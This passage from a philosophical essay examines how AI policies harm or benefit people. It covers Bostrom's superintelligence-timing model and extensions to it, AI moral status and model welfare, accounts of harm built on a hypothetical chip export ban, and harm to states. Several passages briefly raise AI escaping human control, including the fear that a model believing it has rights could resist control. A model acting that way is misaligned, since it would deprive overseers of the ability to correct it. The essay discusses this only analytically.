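(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general formula uses annual death rates. If people face a constant death rate *m*, they live for another 1/*m* years on average. Let *m*₀ be the rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or

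*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97 to nearly 99 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to life and doesn't improve it, the threshold is 33 per cent.

In Bostrom's second model, developers can delay the launch while researchers reduce the risk at a steady rate *r*. His formula for the best launch date implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19 per cent, so developers starting from a 20 per cent risk should wait only about eight months. If researchers remove just a hundredth each year, developers should launch at a risk of 69 per cent, because more people would die while waiting than the extra safety would save.

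Some of the complications Bostrom then adds favour a longer wait. If people value a year of life 3 per cent less for each year they must wait for it, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Waiting also looks better if people dislike risking the years they already have. Other complications favour speed. If life after the launch is twice as good, people should launch at once, even with the 3 per cent discount. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens the wait, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and often less time left. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he suggests developing it quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

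In the paper, Bostrom chooses not to apply the impersonal view, consider AI systems with moral status or examine which countries and companies would gain most. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Adding future people to the model

Bostrom's simplest model is easy to extend to future people. The extension here is an original illustration, not part of his paper. Let *V* be the number of life-years that future people would enjoy for each person now alive, and suppose that only an AI catastrophe would prevent them. Never launching is then worth 40 + *V*, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *V*). Launching is better if

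*x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *V*).

If the population stays at its present size, *V* is roughly the number of years that humanity would otherwise continue.

| Future life-years per living person (*V*) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |

Future people can change the result even if they get less weight than present people. If humanity would otherwise last a million years and an evaluator counts a future life-year at 1 per cent of a present one, *V* is effectively 10,000 and the acceptable risk is 12 per cent.

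The best launch date also gets later as *V* rises. In the example with a 20 per cent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months for people who care only about themselves, about 24 years with *V* at 10,000, and about 51 years with *V* at 100,000.

The extension is biased against superintelligence in one way: it assumes that humanity is safe without it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something else, such as an engineered plague, would destroy humanity's future, and that a successful launch would prevent this. The acceptable risk then never falls below 10 per cent, however large *V* is. A successful launch might also lead to a much larger population. So the impersonal view doesn't necessarily rule out superintelligence, but it supports waiting while waiting makes the launch much safer.

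### Objections to the model

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to a footnote saying that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity killed by the launch. Under the simple formula, it would then be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. The reader thought that most people would find this deal abhorrent. He added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble even worse than this deal, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants.

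Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that it ignores distribution. He also thought that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also care about how equal outcomes are, not only how equal people's chances were.

Those are reasonable replies, but if they are right, life expectancy can't settle the matter. The formula adds up years without regard to who gets them, which is what Rawls objected to in utilitarianism. The deal also looks more like the gamble if a lottery picks the victims, because everyone then has the same prospects beforehand. Frick's version of Scanlon's test compares people's prospects, so it would be hard to use it to tell the two apart.

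Another reader doubted that everyone would get the new medicine. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If one person in a hundred got it, the average would be 53.6 years and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 25 per cent. A third reader pointed out that death isn't the worst outcome, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

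Several critics thought Bostrom had misdescribed living people. Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that people want more than years of good life for themselves. For example, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. An evaluator who counts these preferences gives future people some weight indirectly, even on a person-affecting view. One reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the eight-month example, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 more.

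How strongly people hold such preferences is uncertain. Another participant cited falling birth rates and "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019), a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. Most respondents did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked directly, but more did when told to think about the long-term consequences.

Bostrom doesn't fully endorse the person-affecting view, but he thought it might be one part of a more plausible position and was worth working out separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on anyone in the distant future. They do, but in the extended model, giving future people a small weight has very different consequences from giving them none.

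Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, was not satisfied by such caveats. He called Bostrom's statement that he was adopting only one perspective a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown its conclusion. He also complained that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He admitted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thought a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Future people can't agree or refuse, so counting their losses is about the only protection an evaluation can give them.

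### Who can have interests?

The number of future people depends partly on whether simulated minds count as people. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses for each second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own. His estimate was about 10¹³ if only biological humans count and about 10²⁹ if simulated minds do too.

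The same problem arises for today's AI systems. A law might order developers to shut down any model that fails a safety test, or to train models never to copy themselves. If a constrained party is anything that loses options, a model that is shut down is the most constrained party, because it loses all its options while its developer loses a product. But a thermostat newly limited to 20 degrees also loses options, and the limit does not wrong it. Counting lost options does not show whether the loss matters to the thing that lost them, so an evaluator who uses the constraint standard needs a separate test of what can have interests.

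Philosophers have proposed several tests:

- *Sentience.* Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A mouse passes and a thermostat fails. Nobody has an agreed way to apply this test to a language model.
- *Agency.* Others think that having goals of one's own may be enough, even without feelings. An AI system that pursues a plan for several days might then pass, though critics would say that the goals really belong to its users.
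- *Life.* The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on processes found in living things. Someone who accepts this and the sentience test should expect software on ordinary chips to fail, however intelligently it behaves.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024) that some AI systems have a realistic chance of soon being conscious or having the kind of agency that matters morally. They also argued that companies should start to prepare.

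### Anthropic and Suleyman

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its main models. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, the company says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being whose interests matter morally) but considers the possibility serious enough to justify caution. Anthropic has therefore promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep their weights, according to Lawfare.

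Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is a serious mistake. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, states flatly that "AIs are not conscious" and have no preferences of their own. He gives three main reasons for objecting to Anthropic's approach:

1. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, so it proves nothing when Claude expresses the same uncertainty.
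2. Anthropic encourages Claude to take on human-like qualities, which makes it seem to have a self that needs protection.
3. Consciousness is very likely biological, so describing the matter as uncertain makes the two sides look more evenly matched than they are.

He also fears that people could not control a very capable system that believed it had rights.

Suleyman is right that Claude's own statements are poor evidence. But denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be equally poor evidence, so his argument removes one reason to believe that AI systems have interests but gives no reason to believe that they don't. His biological argument also supports less than he claims. He grants that the science of consciousness isn't settled, and "very likely biological" still leaves some chance that an AI system could be conscious.

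His fear about control concerns the effects of what companies teach their models, not whether the models have interests. It still belongs in an evaluation, because any rule that protects AI systems puts at risk everyone who would suffer if people lost control of AI. A government that shares his fear could forbid companies to teach models that they have rights and still fund research into whether models can suffer.

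### Counting copies

An evaluator who gives AI systems some chance of having interests must also decide whether to count each running copy or only the model. Suppose a law forces a company to retire a model that is running as a million copies, and the evaluator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that such a model matters as much as a person. The expected loss is equivalent to 10,000 people if each copy counts separately, but only a hundredth of a person if the model counts once. The choice of unit affects the result far more than doubling or halving the 1 per cent would.

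It is also unclear what would count as a loss for an AI system. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026 and came back with a stricter filter. If it had any interest in running, the shutdown may have been more like sleep than death, because its weights survived. Training rules bring back the non-identity problem. If a law makes a company train a more obedient model instead of the one it had planned, the obedient model would not have been better off under a different law, because the company would then have built another model.

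Keeping a retired model's weights costs little compared with training it, and it lets the company reverse the retirement later. A legislature that wants the power to shut down dangerous models can therefore let developers store the weights securely instead of making them delete every copy. This precaution makes sense even if there is only a small chance that the models have interests, provided nobody can steal the weights.

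## Is losing an option a harm?

People and firms have interests, unlike thermostats, but they can also lose an option without being worse off. For example, a healthy teenager who doesn't want cough medicine is no worse off for losing the option to take it. Philosophers disagree about when losing an option is a harm, mostly because they disagree about what to compare the loss with.

Suppose that on 1 March a government bans the only maker of a powerful AI chip from selling or leasing it abroad. The ban affects four foreign buyers.

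- A hospital had arranged to buy chips in April to help its doctors read medical scans.
- A bank had a standing offer from the maker, but would never have used the chips or resold them.
- A map company was already leasing chips, and the ban ended the lease. Its supplier of cooling equipment was going to drop it on 2 March anyway, and the chips can't run without cooling.
- A university had no offer. The maker had privately planned to start selling in the university's country that autumn, and the ban made it cancel the plan.

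The table scores how well each buyer is doing, in points. The last two columns give the position at the end of the year.

| Buyer | In February | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Bank | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Map company | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| University | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The points represent the interests of the people behind each organisation. Whether a state itself can be harmed is a separate question.

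### Three accounts of harm

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if she would otherwise have been better off. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg treat this as one of the two most prominent accounts of harm, and the philosopher Erik Carlson thinks it is probably the most widely held. To apply it, we compare the last two columns of the table. The ban leaves the hospital and the university each 10 points worse off, and the others lose nothing. A cost-benefit analysis adds up these same differences.

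A rival account compares a person's position after the event with her position before it. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that a person can sometimes be harmed without being worse off than before. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) discusses his example of a model who is kidnapped and misses the Miss America Pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. She has everything she had before, but the kidnapping has obviously cost her a great deal. The hospital is in much the same position, since it had 50 points in February and has 50 now.

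Perry still prefers the historical test. He argues that courts can define harm as a worsening but, in many cases, base compensation on what would otherwise have happened. *What it means for an event to harm*, a 2024 article in the journal Law and Philosophy, defends another version of the test.

The historical test gives odd results when governments choose the timing of a restriction. If the US government had stopped Anthropic from ever releasing Fable 5, users would have been no worse off than before, so the test would have found no harm to them. Because the government acted after the release, the test finds harm to anyone who had gained from three days of access. Under this test, an official could avoid harming people by making sure they never received anything she might later take away, even though this would leave them no better off.

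Seana Shiffrin rejected both comparisons in "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999). In her best-known example, a rich man drops gold from an aeroplane onto a neighbouring island, and a piece worth $5 million breaks an islander's arm. Shiffrin holds that the gold harmed the islander even if he is better off on balance, because a broken arm is bad in itself. She considers harms to be conditions, such as pain, injury and disability, in which what a person is living through conflicts with their will.

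Shiffrin's account avoids the non-identity problem, since a woman born into a poor and dangerous world in 2250 can be harmed even if she would not otherwise have existed. But on this account the hospital isn't harmed, because it merely fails to improve. A patient whose tumour the new chips would have revealed is in a bad state, but the tumour caused that state, and the ban only made the tumour less likely to be found. Someone who relied on this account alone would overlook most of what people lose when a useful product doesn't reach them.

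### Losses that were coming anyway

Ben Bradley argued in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) that two problems defeat the counterfactual account, although de Villiers-Botha notes in *Harm* (2018) that Bradley also considered it the most plausible account available. The first problem is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces a loss before another cause can. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball strikes his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him almost no harm, because without it he would have lived only a moment longer.

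The map company is in a commercial version of Batman's situation. The ban shut down its chips, but the company would have ended the year with 40 points either way.

Feinberg faced the same problem in a second version of the pageant case, in which another gang would have kidnapped the model if the first gang hadn't. He still thought the first gang harmed her. He suggested that the first wrongdoer makes the victim worse off until the second would have struck, and is also responsible for later losses because only a fluke made that period so short. By this reasoning, the ban harms the map company for one day. Perry objects that a test of what would otherwise have happened should count everything that would have happened, and that there is no reason to stop at 2 March.

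A chip may need one export licence from the country where engineers designed it and another from the country where a factory made it. If both governments refuse, each can truthfully say that its refusal made no difference. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced similar facts in 1927, after two fires joined and burned a property that either would have destroyed alone. It held the railway responsible for one fire liable for the whole loss. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit handles such cases by considering what the acts do together. The two refusals together leave the buyer without chips, so the two governments together harm the buyer.

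The counterfactual answer is still right for a legislator deciding whether to repeal the ban, because repeal would not help the map company. But it is a poor way to decide who should be held responsible for the company's loss. A government that used it for that purpose could excuse almost any restriction by finding another government about to impose the same one.

### Harming and failing to benefit

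Bradley's other problem is that the counterfactual account can count a failure to benefit someone as a harm. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, gives the example. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. That seems wrong, since Batman merely failed to give Robin a present.

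Like Robin, the university never had an offer and doesn't know that it has lost anything, yet the account implies that it suffers exactly the same harm as the hospital.

Hanna defends the account against both objections. Its supporters can accept that failing to benefit people harms them, and add that such harms are usually permissible. But then a chipmaker harms every customer who would have benefited from a sale it chose not to make, and calling something a harm tells us little. Bradley concluded that moral theory should do without the notion of harm. Thieme tries to save it in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* by limiting the comparison to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises.

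Another way to separate the two is to ask what someone had a duty to do. Feinberg imagined a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. Although the patient is better off than with no treatment, Feinberg counts this as harm, because the patient is worse off than if the doctor had done her duty. The philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar argument about governments. He is quoted in Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* as holding that governments must provide people with an adequate range of valuable options, and that breaking this duty "will harm those it is meant to benefit."

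By this standard, the university was harmed only if somebody owed it access. A public health service may well owe its patients access to a good scanner, but it is hard to see why a foreign chipmaker would owe the university anything. The standard also stops critics from using the harm a ban does as evidence that the government breached a duty, because they would have to show the breach before they could call the ban harmful.

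The government's position differs somewhat from Batman's, however, because it stopped a maker that wanted to sell. That is more like seizing the golf clubs on their way to Robin's house, which most people would judge more harshly than Batman's decision to keep his own property. Even if the university ends up 10 points short in both cases, a government that blocks a willing seller interferes with the university, while one that won't share its own supercomputer fails to benefit it.

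### Compared with what?

Alastair Norcross has argued since *Harming In Context* (2005) that it is a mistake to look for one correct comparison. On this view, as Eggleston describes it in *Some Acts Really Harm*, an act can leave a person worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, and there is no further fact about whether it harmed her. When people simply call an act harmful, the context determines which alternative they are comparing it with.

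Suppose the government considered free sale and a complete ban before settling on a quota that gives the hospital half the chips it wanted. The hospital's director, who compares the quota with free sale, calls it harmful, while an official who had feared a complete ban calls it a benefit. Norcross can accept both statements as true.

Eggleston rejects this and defends the standard account, on which some acts simply do harm people. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, worries instead that it's hard to specify the context and the alternative it picks out. He prefers to name the alternative openly and say that the quota *rather than* free sale harms the hospital. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replied that his position and Sinnott-Armstrong's are quite close. Carlson doubts that either approach repairs the counterfactual account.

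Sinnott-Armstrong's habit of naming the alternative is better for judging policy, whether or not his theory is right. Once an evaluator names the alternative, the two verdicts on how the November chip rule affected an Indian data centre no longer conflict. But naming it doesn't show which alternative should matter, and a government that compares every restriction with something worse it might have done will never find that it has harmed anybody.

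### What is an option worth?

The bank has 50 points in every column, so none of these comparisons shows that the ban harmed it. But the ban did take away an option, and whether the bank has a complaint depends on what an option is worth to someone who wouldn't use it.

Economists traditionally value a set of options by its best member. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this the indirect utility approach. If *u*(*x*) is how good option *x* is for the chooser, the value of a set *A* is

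V(*A*) = the highest *u*(*x*) among the options in *A*.

On this approach, removing an option matters only if it was better than every remaining option. The hospital loses its best option, but the bank does not. Foster uses the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering, to show what the approach omits. Her position has the same value under it whether engineering is the only career open to her or she chooses it from a wide range of attractive ones.

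Gerald Dworkin's "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) gives a reason to go further in the bank's direction. Dworkin attacked the assumption, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarises it, that an extra option can't make anyone worse off because people who don't want it can ignore it. He replied that options are not always easy to ignore. Choosing takes time and effort, and once people can choose, others can blame them for their choice or press them to choose differently. For example, patients may sue a hospital for not buying a scan-reading system that it was free to buy. Losing an option can therefore be a benefit. In the invented treaty between Arden and Belmar, both countries saved money when they lost the option of racing each other.

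On the other side, people often don't know what they will want. Foster sets out a formula from the economist Kenneth Arrow that takes this uncertainty into account. Each possible set of future preferences *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ and gives each option a value *u*ᵢ(*x*), so

V(*A*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (the highest *u*ᵢ(*x*) in *A*).

Suppose the bank's ordinary computers are worth 50 points to it and AI chips would be worth 30, but in February there is a one in 20 chance that its business will change and make the chips worth 80. With both options, the bank's expected value is 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 80 = 51.5 points. With computers alone, it is 50. The option to buy chips is therefore worth 1.5 points in February, even if the change never comes and the bank never buys a chip. In that case, the ban worsened the bank's prospects but did not leave it worse off in the end.

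### Freedom as such

In *A Measure of Freedom*, Ian Carter (1999) argued that freedom also has *non-specific value*, meaning value that doesn't reduce to the value of being free to do particular things. He compared it with money, which people want partly for purposes they haven't thought of yet. A list of their present plans would therefore understate its value to them.

The history of AI chips supports Carter's argument. Nvidia sold graphics cards mainly to gamers, but in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two of them to train an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. If a government had asked buyers how they planned to use the cards a few years earlier, and then restricted them, it would have counted the loss to gamers but missed the largest loss, which was to deep learning. This shows that an unused option can be very useful later, but not that freedom is valuable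 for its own sake. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson doubts that it is, because he thinks this would require five conditions that conflict with one another.

If freedom matters as such, it is tempting to measure it by counting options. Pattanaik and Xu showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) how quickly three simple assumptions, or axioms, lead to this method:

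1. All sets with exactly one option offer the same freedom of choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders sets by how many options they contain. Given four different products, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the first axiom makes {*a*} tie with {*c*}. Adding *b* to both makes {*a*, *b*} tie with {*b*, *c*}. The first axiom also makes {*b*} tie with {*d*}, and adding *c* to both makes {*b*, *c*} tie with {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *d*}, whatever the products are. The second axiom makes {*a*, *b*} better than {*b*}. Adding *c* to both makes {*a*, *b*, *c*} better than {*b*, *c*}, and therefore better than every other pair, since all pairs tie. The same steps work for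 larger sets.

Few people accept the conclusion. It implies that someone who can choose between two nearly identical chips has as much freedom as someone who can choose between a chip and a medical degree. Amartya Sen objected that three options a person considers bad, awful and gruesome surely don't give her as much freedom as three she considers good, excellent and superb. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule naive.

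Foster traces the problem to the first axiom, which treats every single option as equal to every other, so that sets can be ranked only by their size. He weakens the second axiom, so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, and keeps only the half of the third about adding options. The result is still a count, though beyond some number further options may add nothing. An evaluator could instead weight the options, so that a scanner for the hospital counts for more than a chip the bank would leave in its box. But someone has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about a ban will probably disagree about the weights too.

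Raz's approach depends less on the number of options. He imagined a man who falls into a pit with enough food to live there for the rest of his life. The man can choose when to eat, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. His many options are all trivial, so he doesn't lead an autonomous life. For Raz, autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options, and someone who keeps an adequate range can lose an option without losing autonomy. The bank clearly keeps an adequate range, and the doctors at the hospital probably do too.

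Raz also thought that bad options, such as the chance to spy on one's neighbours, add nothing to the value of autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this too strong. Wall similarly argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people's range of options may be inadequate unless it includes some immoral ones. Wall also points out that people have an interest in carrying out the plans that matter to them. This interest helps explain a loss that a test of adequacy would miss. A radiologist who has spent three years preparing the hospital's scanning programme loses more than a colleague who was still deciding what to work on, even if both have the same good alternatives left.

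### Coercion and prevention

People can also object to how they lost an option, rather than to the loss of what it was worth. Abizadeh's argument that border controls coerce foreigners is an objection of this kind. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) by distinguishing coercion from prevention. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, describes prevention as stopping people from doing one very specific thing while leaving other options open. Coercion instead makes people do a particular thing, such as pay a tax. Miller accepts that prevention can restrict freedom, but denies that it undermines autonomy if enough good options remain.

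In his example, Jane tells Peter she won't go with him to a certain Thai restaurant but will go to any other. She has ruled out an evening Peter might have enjoyed, but she has not coerced him.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) replies that Jane is nothing like a state. Suppose she credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to that restaurant. He can still eat anywhere else, so Miller would have to say that she doesn't coerce him, which is hard to believe. Raz thought autonomy required independence as well as good options, and Abizadeh argues that a threat of force violates independence however many options are left. He also describes a servant who has plenty of good options and is content to stay, but whose master would beat her if she tried to leave. The threat still subjects her to the master's will.

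Miller gives Abizadeh a harder case, in which a landowner threatens that anyone who lands on his remote Scottish island will be shot. Almost nobody wants to visit the island, so it seems strange to say that the landowner coerces everyone on earth. Abizadeh accepts this result. He says he is no more likely to want to commit murder than to land on the island, yet the law against murder still coerces him and needs a democratic justification.

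Abizadeh is more convincing about threats of force, but his argument doesn't extend easily to people who buy chips, because he counts a threat as coercive only if it threatens force against the person coerced. He allows that a state can coerce people by some methods other than threats and physical force, and one could try to count a ban on their suppliers as one of these. In Miller's terms, the ban merely prevents all four buyers from doing one thing, unless it leaves one of them without an adequate range of options.

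Even if the ban coerced the buyers, that alone would not make it harmful to them. The contented servant may be no worse off because of her master's threat, though she still has good reason to object to it.

### Harm without wrong

A harm is a loss to someone's interests, and a wrong is a breach of what they are owed. Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, gave the standard example of a harm that wrongs nobody. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others". The losers have wasted their efforts, but Mill held that they have no right to protection from this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Similarly, if a richer hospital outbids the first hospital for the last chips on the market, the first hospital loses the same 10 points it would have lost under the ban, but it has not been wronged.

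Mill, by contrast, thought that a law meant to make a product hard or impossible to get is objectionable because it infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. His examples were alcohol, poisons and opium bound for China. So although the chip ban applies only to the maker, Mill would have said that the hospital and the other buyers are the ones who lose liberty. This does not settle whether a government may impose that loss.

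Feinberg held that harm, in the sense that matters to law, requires a wrong. In the definition that Perry quotes, A harms B only if A's act sets back B's interests and violates B's right, and A was at fault and had no justification or excuse. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg acknowledged that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but he reserved the legal sense for cases in which people "invade" an interest.

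Perry sees no reason to define harm in terms of fault and rights, since someone who damages another person's interests seems to harm him whether or not she was at fault. Policy analysts have a further reason to agree with Perry. If harm requires an unjustified act, then a justified ban harms nobody, however many patients go without scans. Officials who believed their ban was justified could then stop looking for ways to soften it.

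A wrong can also occur without a harm. Someone who slips into a stranger's house, naps and leaves everything as it was has wronged the owner, who may never notice. Most philosophers explain the difference in terms of rights, since the owner has a right to control the house while a shopkeeper has no right to her customers.

Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, thinks this explanation is too simple. One of his examples is Lehigh, a Florida property company in the 1970s that paid for buyers to stay nearby and view its land. Leroy Azar, a former employee, followed buyers and persuaded them to cancel their purchases and buy from him instead. Federal law allowed the buyers to cancel within three days, so Lehigh had no right to keep them. A court still found that Azar had wrongfully interfered with Lehigh's business, and Cornell agrees that he wronged the company.

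Similar cases could easily arise with export licences. Suppose a rival gives officials false evidence so that they refuse the map company a licence. The map company never had a right to foreign chips, but it has a grievance against the rival that the general public does not share.

### The four buyers

The table below shows whether the ban harmed each buyer under each account. The rows on the value of options compare the buyer's options with those it would have had without the ban.

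| Account | Hospital | Bank | Map company | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative account | Yes | No | For one day at most | Yes |
| Worse than before | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bad state in itself (Shiffrin) | No, but perhaps its patients | No | No | No |
| Depends on context (Norcross) | Yes, compared with free sale | No, compared with free sale | Yes, compared with an unbroken lease | Yes, compared with the maker's plan |
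| Setback that violates a right (Feinberg) | Only if it had a right to buy | No | Only if it had a right to the lease | Only if it had a right to an offer |
| An option matters only if it is the best | Yes | No | For one day | Yes |
| Every option matters (Carter, or counting) | Yes | Yes | For one day | Yes |
| An adequate range matters (Raz) | Probably not | No | Only if too little is left | Probably not |

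The bank loses something only if every option matters. Anyone who says that a policy harms everyone it constrains is therefore relying on a contested view about the value of freedom. The weaker claim that the ban worsened the bank's prospects requires only a small chance that the bank would have changed its mind.

The hospital and the university get the same answer in almost every row, but the hospital's loss feels more like a harm because it had made plans and perhaps hired staff. If the hospital spent money preparing for chips that never came, the ban cost it more than it cost the university, and the scores should reflect that. If it spent nothing, the main difference is that the hospital knows what it lost, which makes it more likely to complain but is not a reason to give its loss more weight.

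Evaluators who accept the same scores can still identify different victims if they use different comparisons. The counterfactual comparison shows a loss of 20 points, shared by the hospital and the university. Comparing the end of the year with February shows a loss of 10, all of it borne by the map company. Lifting the ban would help only the hospital and the university, so officials deciding whether to keep the ban should use the counterfactual comparison. They can follow Bradley and leave out the word "harm", provided they say which alternative they compared the ban with and deal separately with any buyer who claims that the ban breached a right.

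## Can a state be harmed, or only the people in it?

When a hospital or a bank loses access to chips, the loss is fairly easy to trace to patients, customers and staff. It is harder to identify who is harmed when the affected party is a state. When people say that export controls hurt China or that a treaty is unfair to Malaysia, it isn't obvious whether they mean the government, the population or something over and above both.

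### States, peoples and group agents

Charles Beitz gave an influential individualist answer in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He thought a state's claim to be left alone depends on how justly its institutions treat the people who live under them, so a state's loss matters only through its effects on individuals. He rejected the analogy, which earlier theorists had often drawn, between states and people entitled to run their own lives. On this view, if a chip ban cuts Brazil's national income by 1 per cent, an evaluator should look for the Brazilians who lose jobs or medical treatment, without counting a separate loss to Brazil.

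John Rawls gave peoples claims of their own in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He avoided the word "states" because states had traditionally claimed the right to go to war for their own advantage and to treat their populations as they liked, and he rejected both rights. He held that a people has interests in its independence, territory, self-respect and the safety of its citizens. To find fair rules, Rawls imagined representatives of different peoples who don't know how large, rich or strong their own people is. He thought they would agree to keep treaties, to stay out of one another's affairs and to help societies too poor to support decent institutions.

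One of Rawls's examples shows where he and the individualists disagree. Two countries start out equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because each people had made its own choice. An individualist can reply that a girl born in the pastoral country thirty years later had no part in that choice. The same disagreement could arise if one country builds data centres and another declines to, then asks for access to them.

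Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can have beliefs and goals that differ from its members'. Suppose three ministers agree to restrict an AI model only if it is dangerous and a restriction would work.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a restriction work? | Restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
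| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the cabinet follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself. To be consistent, it has to take at least one position that most of its members reject.

If a state has goals of its own, they can be frustrated, but that may not matter morally. List and Pettit held that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings, and that groups should have whatever rights serve individuals best. A company can sue for breach of contract because people benefit from companies having that right. A state can have a claim that others keep their treaties with it for the same sort of reason. Some philosophers say that goals alone are enough for AI systems to have interests. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to deny that states have interests too.

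### A government that loses tools of repression

Suppose an authoritarian government orders chips to pick dissidents out of crowds and to read scans in public hospitals. A foreign embargo blocks the order. The rulers lose 20 points because their hold on power weakens. Dissidents gain 30 and patients lose 15.

Individualism alone doesn't settle this case, because rulers are individuals too. Counting everybody gives a total of −5. An evaluator who refuses to count the rulers' interest in repression, as some economists refuse to count a burglar's interest in a stolen television, gets +15. Rawls would probably call this government an "outlaw state", which violates human rights and so can't demand that other peoples leave it alone. He extended full protection, though, to "decent" peoples that are not democracies but consult their members and respect basic human rights. List and Pettit could accept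 that the embargo frustrates the state's goals and still deny that the state has any right to pursue them, since a right to repress people would not serve individuals.

So all these philosophers have grounds to dismiss the government's complaint, but not the patients'. A patient who misses a diagnosis loses just as much under a dictatorship as in a democracy, even if officials mean to target only the regime and not its people, as they often say.

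### Domination between states

Pettit's "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010) gives states grounds to complain of domination even when they have lost nothing. Domination means being exposed to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. The classic example is a slave who can do as he pleases, but only because his kind master lets him. Pettit thought that a people is in a similar position if its government can act only with a stronger country's permission. Multinational companies and international organisations can also dominate a country. His remedies include international bodies in which governments have to give reasons that others can accept, and alliances among weaker states.

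An individualist can accept most of this. If a foreign government can overrule a country's decisions, the votes of that country's citizens control less than they appear to. But Pettit limited the claim against domination to representative states, because citizens who have no control over their government don't lose any when a foreign government controls it instead.

*The Domination of States* challenges this restriction, arguing that dominating any state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to found and change their own political order. This is convincing when a foreign power decides who governs a dictatorship, because the people then have to remove both the dictator and the foreign power's control. It is less convincing when the foreign power only withholds surveillance chips, because that may make the dictator easier to remove.

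### Access that another government can withdraw

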